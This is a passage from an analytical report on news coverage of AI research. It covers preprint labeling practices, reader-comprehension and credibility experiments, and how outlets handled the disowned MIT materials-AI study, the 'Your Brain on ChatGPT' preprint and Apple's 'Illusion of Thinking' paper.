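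A story can exaggerate one study and still give readers roughly the right idea of where the field is going. It can also report a study accurately but mislead readers about the field, for example by treating one negative result as proof that AI progress has stalled. Critics said coverage of Apple's 2025 paper on reasoning models made this mistake.

Neglect of important research is harder to detect than exaggeration. Marcus points out that the transistor attracted little attention when it first appeared. If newspapers ignore an important AI paper, researchers doing a content analysis have no article to code. They would have to start with a list of papers that experts considered important and look for coverage of them.

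### Tone and accuracy

Studies of AI news mostly examine its themes or sentiment, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Neither is a good measure of accuracy. The report that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis is glowing and correct. The report that Facebook shut down its chatbots in a panic was gloomy, but it was false. A coder following Vicsek and colleagues' rules would probably have classified the Facebook story under costs. More stories like it would have made the press look less prone to hype, because the researchers defined hype as positive. They acknowledge that later studies should also cover "doomsday hype".

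The samples are also too broad to show how well the press covers research. Most include any article whose main subject is AI, such as a story about a company's investments or a new law. If a newspaper covered regulation very well and preprints very badly, its average score would not show the difference.

The critics' cases are therefore consistent with the counts. The critics showed that respected outlets sometimes get AI research badly wrong, while the counts suggest that extravagant promises were uncommon in a few elite newspapers, mostly before ChatGPT. Neither gives an error rate, and errors may be rare even if the worst stories reach the most people. The Facebook coverage fits that pattern, since the early, mostly factual reports attracted far less attention than the sensational ones six weeks later.

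Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by applying the Cardiff team's method to a random sample of AI papers and company reports. Coding 300 papers and their news coverage would take roughly 1,000 hours at the Cardiff team's pace.

Applying this method to AI coverage would require two changes. Researchers often revise preprints after the news has appeared, so coders would need the version that was online when the reporter wrote the story. They would also need specialists to check whether the paper's claims followed from its results. Otherwise, a news story that repeated "91% accuracy" from the Stanford summary would count as accurate.

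## How news stories label unreviewed studies and what readers understand

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, just over half of the news stories in one large sample gave any sign that the preprints they mentioned were uncertain. Journalists generally think they should say when a study has not been peer reviewed, but many doubt that readers will understand. They are mostly right about the word "preprint", which only about 10% of American adults in one study could define. In two experiments, calling a study a preprint made no clear difference to how credible people found its results. Stating that it has not been peer reviewed seems to make a small difference. The experiments used findings from COVID-19 research, psychology and economics, so the results may not apply to AI.

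### What news stories said about COVID-19 preprints

In the doctoral thesis *Unreviewed Science in the News*, Fleerackers (2023) analyzed 457 online stories that mentioned COVID-19 preprints posted between January and April 2020 on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint sites for biology and medicine. Fleerackers and four colleagues chose the 100 preprints with the most coverage and the 15 English-language outlets that mentioned such preprints most often. The outlets included the New York Times, the Guardian, specialist medical sites, the self-publishing platform Medium, and sites that mostly repost other outlets' stories.

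Two coders looked for four signs of uncertainty.

| Sign of uncertainty | Example | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Says the study is not peer reviewed | "has yet to be peer-reviewed" | 38% |
| Calls the study a preprint | "Two new preprints" | 22% |
| Says the results need checking | "further scientific research is required" | 22% |
| Says the work is preliminary | "The research is still early" | 17% |
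| Any of the four | | 58% |

Only the first two are preprint labels, since a reporter can call for more research after a peer-reviewed study too. The share of stories with a real label was therefore between 38% and 58%. The coding was also lenient, because a story that mentioned several preprints counted if it attached a sign to any one of them. About half the stories with a sign had only one.

Most stories (81%) used words such as "study" or "paper" to identify their source as research. About 19% linked to a preprint without identifying it as research, so a reader would have had to click on an ordinary-looking phrase to find out where the claim came from.

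Only 46 stories, or 10%, explained what a preprint is, and some explanations sounded like praise. Wired described preprints as "not peer-reviewed, but available for people to try", and Foreign Affairs New Zealand called them "the 21st century way to report data almost in real time".

The outlets differed widely. The table shows seven of the 15.

| Outlet | Stories | Used the word "preprint" | Said the study was not peer reviewed | Any of the four signs |
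|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 17 | 65% | 53% | 88% |
| Medscape | 15 | 73% | 40% | 87% |
| Medical News | 23 | 65% | 39% | 83% |
| The Guardian | 24 | 13% | 46% | 63% |
| New York Times | 29 | 3% | 38% | 45% |
| The Conversation | 41 | 12% | 24% | 41% |
| Medium | 25 | 12% | 16% | 32% |

Part of the gap comes from the kinds of stories the outlets ran. A story mainly about one preprint had almost ten times the odds of including a sign of uncertainty as a story that cited a preprint in passing. About 65% of Medical News's stories were mainly about a preprint, compared with 14% at the New York Times and 5% at The Conversation. But story type can't explain Wired's record. Wired included a sign of uncertainty in 88% of its stories although only 18% were mainly about a preprint, so a newsroom can evidently label preprints even when it mentions them briefly.

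In the Journalist's Resource article *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies*, John Inglis, a co-founder of bioRxiv and medRxiv, cautioned that the sample covered only the first months of the pandemic, when editors had moved reporters from other beats onto the story and many were still learning what a preprint was. He thought labeling had improved since then but gave no figures.

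In *Making science public*, Fleerackers, Chtena and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on journalists' use of preprints and found that 42% to 61% of preprint stories did not disclose that the work was unreviewed. The 457 stories are at the low end of that range.

### How journalists find and check preprints

Before the pandemic, professional guidance generally discouraged reporters from covering unreviewed research. In 2018 Fiona Fox, the director of the UK's Science Media Centre, warned that preprints could destroy the embargo system, in which journals show reporters a paper early if they agree not to publish before a set date. This gives them time to call experts. Fox feared that once a national newspaper had reported a finding, nobody could take it back. Scientists who disagreed replied that peer-reviewed papers carried similar risks. Fleerackers and colleagues point out in their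 review that embargoes also let journals influence which studies get attention.

In *Science in motion* (Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues, 2022), 19 health and science journalists described how they used preprints during the pandemic. They found them by searching preprint servers and watching social media, and through press releases and the scientists they interviewed. They liked that preprints were free to read and came out months before the journal versions. One freelancer said, "When people are dying, you gotta get things going a little bit." That urgency is a good reason to report an unreviewed COVID-19 study, but it would seldom justify rushing out a story about a new chatbot.

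The journalists found it hard to check preprints, even when they had advanced science degrees. Many compared a preprint with other studies and asked outside scientists for an opinion. Some called this their "own peer review". When a deadline was close or no expert was free, some relied on gut instinct, according to Nieman Lab's *How the Covid-19 pandemic pushed preprint-based journalism into the mainstream* (2022), an article by two of the researchers.

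An expert who reads a preprint for a reporter does part of a referee's job before the story runs. But the reporter picks the expert, who may have only an hour to read the paper, and the authors do not have to answer the criticism. In the interview with The Journalist's Resource, Fleerackers suggested that reporters ask how many people or samples the study included, who paid for it, whether it agrees with earlier work, and why the authors decided to promote it before review. She said a completely new result may be a discovery, but it may also mean that something went wrong in the study.

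Many of the 19 journalists thought it important to tell readers that a study was a preprint or had not passed peer review, but admitted that readers probably would not know what either term meant. About half of preprint stories had no label, so journalists who believe in labeling may not always do it. Another possible explanation is that these 19 were more careful than most, since they were specialists and many of the people who wrote about COVID-19 were not.

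### The rise and fall of preprint coverage

The thesis also reports how often 94 English-language outlets mentioned preprints from four servers, including arXiv, between January 2014 and June 2021. Fleerackers and colleagues compared these mentions with those of papers indexed in Web of Science, a large database of published research.

| Year | Preprints as a share of all research mentions | arXiv preprints alone |
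|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 2020 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 2021, to June | 4.6% | 0.5% |

Nearly all of the jump in 2020 came from COVID-19 preprints. Coverage of preprints on other subjects hardly changed, so the pandemic did not make journalists more willing to report unreviewed work in general. Even at the peak, more than 95% of the mentions were of published papers.

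News coverage of preprints then fell. In *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic*, Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024) followed 92 of the same outlets to the end of 2023 and increased the number of servers to nine. Their modelled estimate for December 2023 was about 474 preprint mentions, 68% below the 1,474 they forecast if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. For bioRxiv and medRxiv together, the shortfall was 77%.

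The 68% figure depends heavily on the forecast, which assumes that mentions would have kept growing at the same percentage rate for four more years. Preprints still made up about 2.1% of research mentions at the end of 2023, up from 1.4% in 2019, although the 2023 figure includes more servers. So preprint coverage had fallen a long way from its peak but may not have dropped below its pre-pandemic level.

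Alperin and colleagues believe that journalists became more cautious after seeing flawed preprints mislead the public. The earlier interviews support this, since the specialists said they covered preprints only when the likely benefit outweighed the risk. But a count of stories doesn't show why reporters passed over a paper. Mentions of published papers also ended up 35% below their forecast, which suggests that outlets were covering less research of every kind. That may explain some of the drop in preprint stories.

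arXiv was the only server whose coverage matched the forecast. That estimate is very uncertain, though. Its margin of error would allow coverage to be almost half below the forecast or almost half above it.

Neither study separates AI or computer science from the physics and mathematics on arXiv, so the figures do not show how often the press covers AI preprints. Public interest in AI after the launch of ChatGPT could have hidden a fall in coverage of other subjects. From 2014 to mid-2021, the 94 outlets mentioned arXiv preprints about 7,000 times, or roughly ten times per outlet per year. The studies also leave out company reports that never appeared on one of the servers. They counted mentions but did not record whether stories labeled the papers as unreviewed, so they cannot show whether reporters label arXiv papers more or less often than medical ones.

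### What readers think "preprint" means

Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,702 definitions of "preprint" in 2021 for *Public understanding of preprints*. About half came from two samples of American adults and the rest from students at a US university. Everyone first read a news story about a COVID-19 preprint. The researchers randomly chose whether each person's version called the study a preprint and explained that it was unreviewed. They then asked each person what "preprint" means in a scientific news article.

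A definition counted as technically accurate if it included at least one of three facts: the paper is not peer reviewed, it is publicly available, or no scientific journal has published it yet.

| What the definition included | Adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not peer reviewed | 5% | 20% |
| At least one of the three facts | 10% | 28% |
| One of the three facts, or that the findings are preliminary | 17% | 43% |

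Reading the explanation in the story made the students more likely to give an accurate definition, but it made no detectable difference to the other adults. Older and better educated people did better, as did people who knew more science, but all of these relationships were weak.

Many people had clearly guessed the meaning of "preprint" from its parts. One compared it to "a trailer for a movie", which is roughly right. Others seemed to have read it as "reprint", and a few of them suspected plagiarism. Some thought it was a news article that nobody had proofread. The most worrying answers came from people who took the word as a mark of quality. One student thought it meant that researchers had reviewed the article before a news site published it, and trusted it more because it had "gone through multiple sets of eyes".

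The 10% figure may be a little low. Coders rejected answers such as "hasn't been published yet" because they did not mention a scientific journal, and the question's reference to a news article probably encouraged people to talk about news. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) reported that 17% of the general public understand the word "preprint", which matches the looser standard in the table's last row. By either standard, most readers would learn little from the word alone.

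A reader may also understand a warning that outside experts have not checked a study and still write "I don't know" when asked a few minutes later to define "preprint." Experiments on credibility come closer to measuring whether a label works.

### Whether a label makes a study less credible

*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports five such experiments. In four, people read short descriptions of five findings, such as that poverty drains people's attention, and rated each one's credibility from 1 to 7. The researchers told some participants that the findings came from preprints and others that they came from peer-reviewed articles. All five had really appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so any difference in the ratings came from the label. In the other experiment, Study 3, people rated preprints and peer-reviewed articles in general.

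| Study | Participants | What they learned about preprints | Average credibility, preprint and reviewed | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 in Germany | Only the word "preprint" | 4.09 and 4.24 | No |
| 2 | 466 in the US | Only the word "preprint" | 4.58 and 4.73 | No |
| 3 | 52 in Germany | A paragraph about peer review | 4.00 and 5.63 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 students in Germany | A paragraph about peer review | 3.67 and 4.15 | Yes |
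| 5 | 727 in the US, in four groups | Preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.42 and 4.65 | Yes, barely |
| | | A short explanation from the study's authors | 4.39 and 4.65 | Yes |
| | | The same explanation with no source | 4.31 and 4.65 | Yes |

The paragraph in Studies 3 and 4 explained that in peer review, other scientists judge a paper, suggest improvements and recommend whether to publish it. It also called peer review the "gold standard" of scientific journals, which may have encouraged people to rate preprints lower. The gap in Study 3 is probably so large because people rated both kinds of research side by side, right after reading how they differ, a comparison news readers rarely make.

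Study 5 was the closest to what a reporter might do. Some participants read a three-sentence explanation that independent researchers usually evaluate a paper's quality and recommend for or against publishing it, and that this paper had not yet gone through that process. They rated the findings about 0.3 points lower than people who believed the findings were peer reviewed.

To the researchers' surprise, a bare statement that preprints are not peer reviewed lowered credibility almost as much, by 0.23 points. The three preprint groups did not differ significantly from one another. Wingen's first two studies detected no effect from the word "preprint", but ratings were 0.15 points lower both times, so the word may have a very small effect. Fleerackers and colleagues, in their study of definitions, cite Wingen's experiments as showing that a brief statement about peer review has no effect, but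 that result applies only to the word "preprint" in the first two studies.

People who had the explanation did seem to understand better what was missing than people who had only the bare statement. When Wingen and colleagues asked whether somebody had strictly controlled the quality of the research, those with only the statement averaged 4.27 out of 7, and those with the explanation averaged about 3.8. The two groups rated the findings about the same. Unfortunately, the explanation lowered credibility more among the people who need it least, those who said they already knew how scientists publish.

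Labels in real news stories probably affect readers less than the labels in Study 5 did. Participants in that study had to answer questions about what they had read, and the researchers excluded the 30% who failed twice. Someone skimming the news on a phone is more like the excluded participants.

The paper a reporter reads may not include a warning that it is unreviewed. Wingen and colleagues checked 200 preprints in psychology and social science and found that 28% were labeled as preprints, 16% were labeled as not peer reviewed, and none included an explanation that peer review is a form of quality control.

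### Whether honesty about uncertainty costs trust

Some journalists and scientists worry that labeling a study as unreviewed will make readers distrust the people behind the story. Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* with 431 adults and 837 students, who had also defined "preprint". The participants read a version of a Washington Post story about mixing brands of COVID-19 booster vaccine. Some versions called the vaccine study a preprint "not yet evaluated by outside experts or published in a scientific journal".

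| Average rating | Adults, without and with the label | Students, without and with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a label (1–5) | 3.20 and 3.56 | 2.72 and 3.74 |
| Found the science uncertain (1–7) | 3.59 and 3.51 | 3.67 and 4.06 |
| Trusted the scientists (1–5) | 3.62 and 3.61 | 3.77 and 3.81 |
| Trusted the news story (1–7) | 4.78 and 4.70 | 4.94 and 4.93 |

Both groups noticed the label, but only the students took it to mean that the science was less certain. The adults may not have noticed it reliably. Even those whose story had no label scored slightly above the middle of the scale when asked whether it had one, which suggests that many were guessing. Adults who were surer they had seen a label tended to find the science more certain, perhaps because some thought "preprint" was a sign of quality.

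Trust in the scientists hardly changed in either group. The samples were large enough to make a change of more than about a quarter of a point unlikely, so a label seems to reduce trust little, if at all. But the adults' result is weak reassurance, because they did not take the label as a warning.

The researchers also varied whether the story hedged its claims with words such as "may" and "could". Hedging made the adults see the science as slightly less certain, which the label had not done. This effect was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that hedging may convey uncertainty to ordinary readers better than a technical label does. Hedging did not reduce the adults' trust.

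Stronger statements of doubt may put readers off. In *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain*, Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested a story about the first COVID-19 vaccines. The preprint label again made no difference to trust. But Wicke and colleagues report that when the story hedged its claims and also spelled out what scientists did not know, people responded less favorably to both the article and the vaccine. To explain the difference from the booster study, they suggest that the stakes felt higher with the first vaccines, or that people had got used to uncertainty by the time of the later study. Most AI studies do not involve a personal medical decision, so the reaction might be milder.

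Readers' trust may also depend on who raises the doubts. In a 2008 experiment that Fleerackers cites, Jensen gave college students news stories about cancer research. The students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the story reported the study's limitations as described by its own scientists. A scientist who volunteers a weakness may seem honest, while the same point from a rival may sound like an attack.

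In Wingen's fifth study, by contrast, it made no significant difference whether the explanation of peer review came from the authors. Wingen measured belief in the findings, while Jensen measured trust in people. A caveat from the authors could therefore help their reputation without weakening the warning.

### What a useful label would say

Fleerackers and Ratcliff recommend that journalists briefly explain peer review and tell readers that findings may change, according to the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint*. Fleerackers said that simply calling a study a preprint "doesn't seem to move the needle". A PLOS blog post argues that short explanations often fail because people do not understand peer review either. If so, "not peer reviewed" replaces one technical term with another, and it is better to say in ordinary words who has checked the work.

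For the April 2026 preprint on ten minutes of chatbot use, a label based on these results might read:

> The researchers posted this early result online before independent experts had checked it for a journal or conference. Those experts look for mistakes and can ask for changes, so the findings may change. The researchers say they tested people only right after taking the AI away, so they do not know how long the effect lasts.

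Nobody has tested this wording on readers of AI news. It leaves out the word "preprint", which most people misunderstand, and describes what reviewers do, as Wingen's explanation did. The last sentence gives a specific limitation and attributes it to the researchers, as in Jensen's experiment. If space is short, an editor could put "Early result, not yet checked by outside experts" under the headline.

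The label should also come early, because many readers will stop reading before they reach a note near the end of the story, such as Engadget's. Neither Wingen's team nor Wicke's varied the label's position, so this advice is based on how people read news in general.

A standard label lowers the credibility of good and bad preprints alike, so it can't help readers identify which ones are wrong. Most preprints change little between posting and publication. An outside expert's opinion of the particular study is more useful, if the reporter has time to get one.

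AI stories also need labels that these experiments did not cover. When a company reports on its own product, readers should know that the company ran the tests and whether anyone else has repeated them. For a computer-checked proof, such as that of the Riemann hypothesis, "not peer reviewed" would be true but misleading unless the reporter added that independent computer checks had confirmed every step.

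## What happens when a reported result is withdrawn or disputed

News outlets sometimes correct a story when a university disowns the research behind it, but they have less reason to revisit one when other scientists merely dispute the findings. Three AI preprints from 2024 and 2025 illustrate this. After MIT disowned one about AI in a materials laboratory, several organizations corrected what they had published. Researchers criticized the other two, about essay writing with ChatGPT and puzzles that defeated AI models, but the authors stood by them. In medicine, one large study found 234 newspaper articles about initial findings that later research did not support, and only four articles that reported this lack of support.

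### The study of 1,018 scientists

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint on whether AI speeds up invention, a question economists had little data about. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an experiment at an unnamed US company. The company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials. It introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and chose at random which teams got it first, so the teams still waiting served as a control group.

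Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The reported gains were uneven, with output rising 81% among the top tenth of scientists and little among the bottom third. In all, 82% of the scientists, including ones who had gained from the tool, said they were less satisfied with their work.

The Wall Street Journal profiled Toner-Rodgers in December, with a photograph of him between Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the best-known economists at MIT. Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called the work "fantastic", and Autor said "I was floored". The findings suited neither of them. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Autor had hoped AI would narrow the gap between workers, and that Acemoglu doubted it would make them much more productive. Praise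 from people whose views a result contradicts is usually a good sign, and a reporter could reasonably have taken it as one.

Official bodies also cited the preprint. Testimony in Congress cited it in the month it appeared. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, presented it as one of three case studies and did not mention that it was unreviewed. Five days later, in the speech *The transformative power of AI*, European Central Bank president Lagarde (2025) cited it first among three studies suggesting that AI helps high performers most.

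### Doubts in January and a statement in May

On January 5, 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Autor and Acemoglu to question the paper's integrity. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and thought the tool sounded too good for 2022. He could think of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he did not see why either would keep such a success secret. "They should be boasting about it," he told Dugan and Lahart.

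The professors could not resolve his questions and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. The public did not learn of this until May.

| Date | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| January 5 | | Elkan emails Autor and Acemoglu |
| January 14 | The Atlantic releases a podcast interview with Toner-Rodgers | The professors start looking into Elkan's questions |
| Early February | | MIT begins a confidential review |
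| March 5 | Toner-Rodgers presents the work at a Materials Research Society workshop | |
| March 27 | The Congressional Research Service summarizes the preprint | |
| April 1 | Lagarde cites it | |
| April 30 | Quanta Magazine describes its results as "striking" | |
| May 16 | MIT disowns the paper | |

MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the preprint, and when he did not, it asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. The university also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. The statement added that he was no longer at MIT.

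More than four months passed between Elkan's email and that statement. MIT could hardly denounce a student based on one email, and privacy law still prevents it from revealing what its review found. But the podcast, briefing, speech and Quanta article all appeared during that time, and the people who produced them could not have known that the paper's best-known supporters had begun to doubt it. Acemoglu and Autor said they eventually spoke out because the paper was influencing forecasts about AI and science even though no journal had published it.

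Dugan and Lahart, who investigated the case for The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. But he told fellow students in a message in May that he had real data from a company and had faked the agreement to use it after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M told the newspaper that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. In January, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled the address could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning.

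### What a materials scientist noticed

Ben Shindel's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025) listed the warning signs on the day of MIT's announcement. Shindel, a materials scientist, could name only four companies that might fit the preprint's description, and none fitted well, because few firms work on metals, polymers and biological materials at once. The preprint reduced the "quality" of every new material to a single number, although a lab may care most about how durable or cheap a material is. A chart of how much the new materials resembled existing ones looked strangely like a chart in a paper on drugs that Toner-Rodgers had cited. Nearly every analysis also produced a clean, statistically significant result, which is rare in a real workplace.

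The clues are easier to see in hindsight. Shindel admits reading the press coverage months earlier, finding the results unsurprising and not opening the preprint. Other clues were not available to reporters at the time. Dugan and Lahart obtained two early drafts, and the number of research teams fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft.

Peer review might not have helped. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, which would mean its editors had not rejected it. Shindel thinks it would eventually have been published, because referees for an economics journal would probably have missed the mistakes about materials. That is a guess, but the problem was in the data, which referees in any field usually accept as reported.

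Acemoglu and Autor, who praised the preprint in the press, are experts on technology and work, not materials, and the preprint thanked both of them for their guidance. A reporter who wanted an independent opinion needed a materials scientist. Reporters could have asked Robert Palgrave, a chemist who has criticized other claims about AI and materials and who raised doubts about the preprint's measure of novelty when it first came out.

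### Who corrected the record

| Publisher | Original use of the preprint | After MIT's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine | Described the experiment and built part of an article around it | Left the text intact, added notes at the top and bottom, and put an asterisk beside each reference to the study |
| The Atlantic | Interviewed Toner-Rodgers for a 51-minute podcast | Added a note above the episode's description |
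| Congressional Research Service | Summarized it as one of three case studies | Removed the summary, rewrote the conclusion and explained the change |
| The Decoder | Reported the findings | Published a new story about MIT's statement |
| European Central Bank | Cited it in Lagarde's speech | Had added no correction by July 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service made the most thorough correction. The first version of its report contrasted Toner-Rodgers's study, in which AI helped the best scientists most, with two studies in which it helped less experienced workers most. The revised version removes both the study and the contrast, so readers are not left with an unsupported conclusion. A short note names the paper and quotes the MIT economics department's advice not to rely on it.

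Quanta Magazine kept the text of *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) and used asterisks to mark exactly which passages are affected. This preserves an honest record of what the magazine published. But other scientists in the article discuss why the laboratory's researchers felt so miserable, and readers have to work out how much of that discussion is still valid.

A note on a podcast is easier to miss. The listing for The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025) puts the correction first, but the original description below it still refers to "a new study" showing AI's "profound impact on scientific productivity". People who listened in January, or who press play without reading the listing, will not see the note. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* acknowledges that the site had covered the original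 findings. Because it is a new story, it can reach people who would never reopen the old one.

Lagarde's speech also cites two other studies, of entrepreneurs and investors, so her point does not depend on the preprint alone. But the footnote still cites a paper that its own university has disowned. The speech is a historical document, which is a reason to leave its wording alone, but the bank could add a note, as Quanta did.

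These five outlets are not a random sample, and outlets that made no correction are harder to find than those that did. Still, most of the five acted, and MIT had made it easy by issuing a dated public statement that editors could quote without having to judge the science. The prodigy's downfall was also news in itself. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists articles about it from TechCrunch, The Economist and others, published within about a week of the statement.

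### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The second paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is a preprint of about 200 pages that Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and her colleagues posted in June 2025. Nobody has accused it of fraud. The researchers asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays in three sessions while wearing a headset that recorded electrical activity in the brain. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no help. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals from different parts of the brain are related, and struggled to quote from the essays they had just written.

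Both results are plausible, but neither shows lasting harm. Shindel's review of the preprint, *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*, points out that people who generate an essay with a chatbot spend their time reading and editing, while people who write one spend it composing and typing. Different activities should produce different brain signals. People also naturally remember less of a text they did not write.

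The subtitle makes a bigger claim, the "accumulation of cognitive debt", which implies that the effects build up and remain after people stop using the chatbot. Only the optional fourth session tested this. In that session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had written unaided used it. Eighteen people returned, nine from each group, so the evidence for a lasting effect came from the nine who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided. Those who chose to return may also have differed from those who did not.

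The number of statistical tests is another weakness. With 32 electrodes, there are about a thousand directed pairs to compare, and a threshold of P < 0.05 would flag about 50 of them even if ChatGPT made no difference. For some tests, the researchers applied a standard correction meant to keep false positives to a small share of the significant results. Shindel still expects hundreds of false positives. That seems too pessimistic if the team applied the correction properly, but he says the preprint gave too little detail to check.

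Shindel describes a Twitter thread that got about 17 million impressions in a day and prompted people to ask whether ChatGPT had cut brain connectivity by 47%. The study mainly compared different people doing different tasks, so it could not show that anyone's brain had lost half its connections.

Kosmyna's team tried to restrain the coverage. On the project's website, they answered "No!" to the question of whether chatbots make people dumber, and asked journalists to avoid words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", which they had not used in the paper. But their own wording was hardly neutral. They wrote in the abstract that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Kosmyna also told TIME that she had released the paper before peer review because she feared a policymaker would soon propose "GPT kindergarten". The Media Lab had a page celebrating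 the coverage, so an editor who saw it would have had little reason to think the lab was unhappy with the coverage.

TIME also repeated a mistake by the researchers. Kosmyna told the magazine that she had deliberately left the model version out of the paper, and that AI summaries had invented the detail that the study used GPT-4o. Shindel found that the preprint does mention GPT-4o. Searching the document for the term would have revealed the error.

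In January 2026 Stankovic and colleagues posted a methodological comment on the preprint. They questioned the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and whether other researchers could reproduce it, and noted inconsistencies in the reported results. They offered these criticisms to help prepare the paper for peer review, which it had not yet passed. Editors had much less to act on than they did with MIT's statement about Toner-Rodgers, because the comment did not say that the data were false and no institution had told anyone to stop citing the paper. Four months later, Fast Company's story about ten minutes of chatbot use still cited what appears to be this study.

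The two MIT cases called for different corrections. Reporters who described Toner-Rodgers's preprint accurately still misled their readers, because the paper was unreliable. Reporters could have avoided most of the trouble with the essay study by describing it accurately. An outlet that wrote about "brain damage" should have corrected the story whether or not anyone criticized the paper.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

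Skeptical findings about AI can spread in the same way. *The Illusion of Thinking*, released in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

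Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

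The Guardian's headline was "Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems, study finds". The quoted phrase is from the abstract, so the headline did not exaggerate the paper. Others went further and took the paper as proof that AI cannot reason. Gary Marcus, whose criticisms of AI hype appear earlier, wrote in the same newspaper about "billion-dollar AIs" that break down over puzzles a child can do. Few adults could write out the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, though a child can learn the method.

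The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every move was right. The table shows how this affects an imaginary model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and uses about ten tokens (word fragments) per move.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect answer |
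|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,300 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 | Practically zero |

A model that had the right method for the puzzle could therefore appear to collapse just because small errors add up. The table also supports part of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared rebuttal that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude and posted within days. It argued that the models ran out of space because the Apple team allowed them at most 64,000 tokens. That limit is a good explanation for the failures at fifteen disks, but not for those at ten, where the full list of moves fits easily.

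The rebuttal's other main point was stronger. In a second puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers included such cases anyway and marked the models wrong for not solving them. But the models also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in eleven moves.

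Lawsen later explained that the rebuttal had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Many people who shared it had taken it as a serious refutation. Neither the rebuttal nor the paper it criticized had been peer reviewed when it went viral.

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues posted *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, for which they reran two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages so they wouldn't run out of space, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. Given only solvable versions of the river puzzle, the models easily handled more than 100 pairs. Apple's team was therefore partly right about the models of the time. The limits were real for the Tower of Hanoi, but the most dramatic failures on the river puzzle came largely from the test.

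Later results have undercut the broader claim that AI cannot reason. In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system of small language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each model handled a single move, and several voted on it. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the result shows reliable execution more than insight. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later is far better evidence of reasoning. A reader who remembers only the June 2025 headlines would be badly misinformed about AI today, even though the Apple researchers did observe the failures they reported.

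It is hard to say what an outlet should correct in such a case. The Guardian's story described what a set of models did in spring 2025, and that has not changed. A note about the unsolvable puzzles would be fair, but readers would learn more from a new story about what later models can do.

### How often newspapers report that a finding failed

The best figures on follow-up coverage come from medicine. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon and colleagues (2012) took the ten papers from the 1990s on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that newspapers had covered most and looked for later studies of the same questions, up to 2011.

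Seven of the ten were initial studies, meaning the first to report a particular finding. Later research refuted or greatly weakened six of them, and the seventh looked unlikely to be true. Of the other three papers, later work confirmed two and weakened one.

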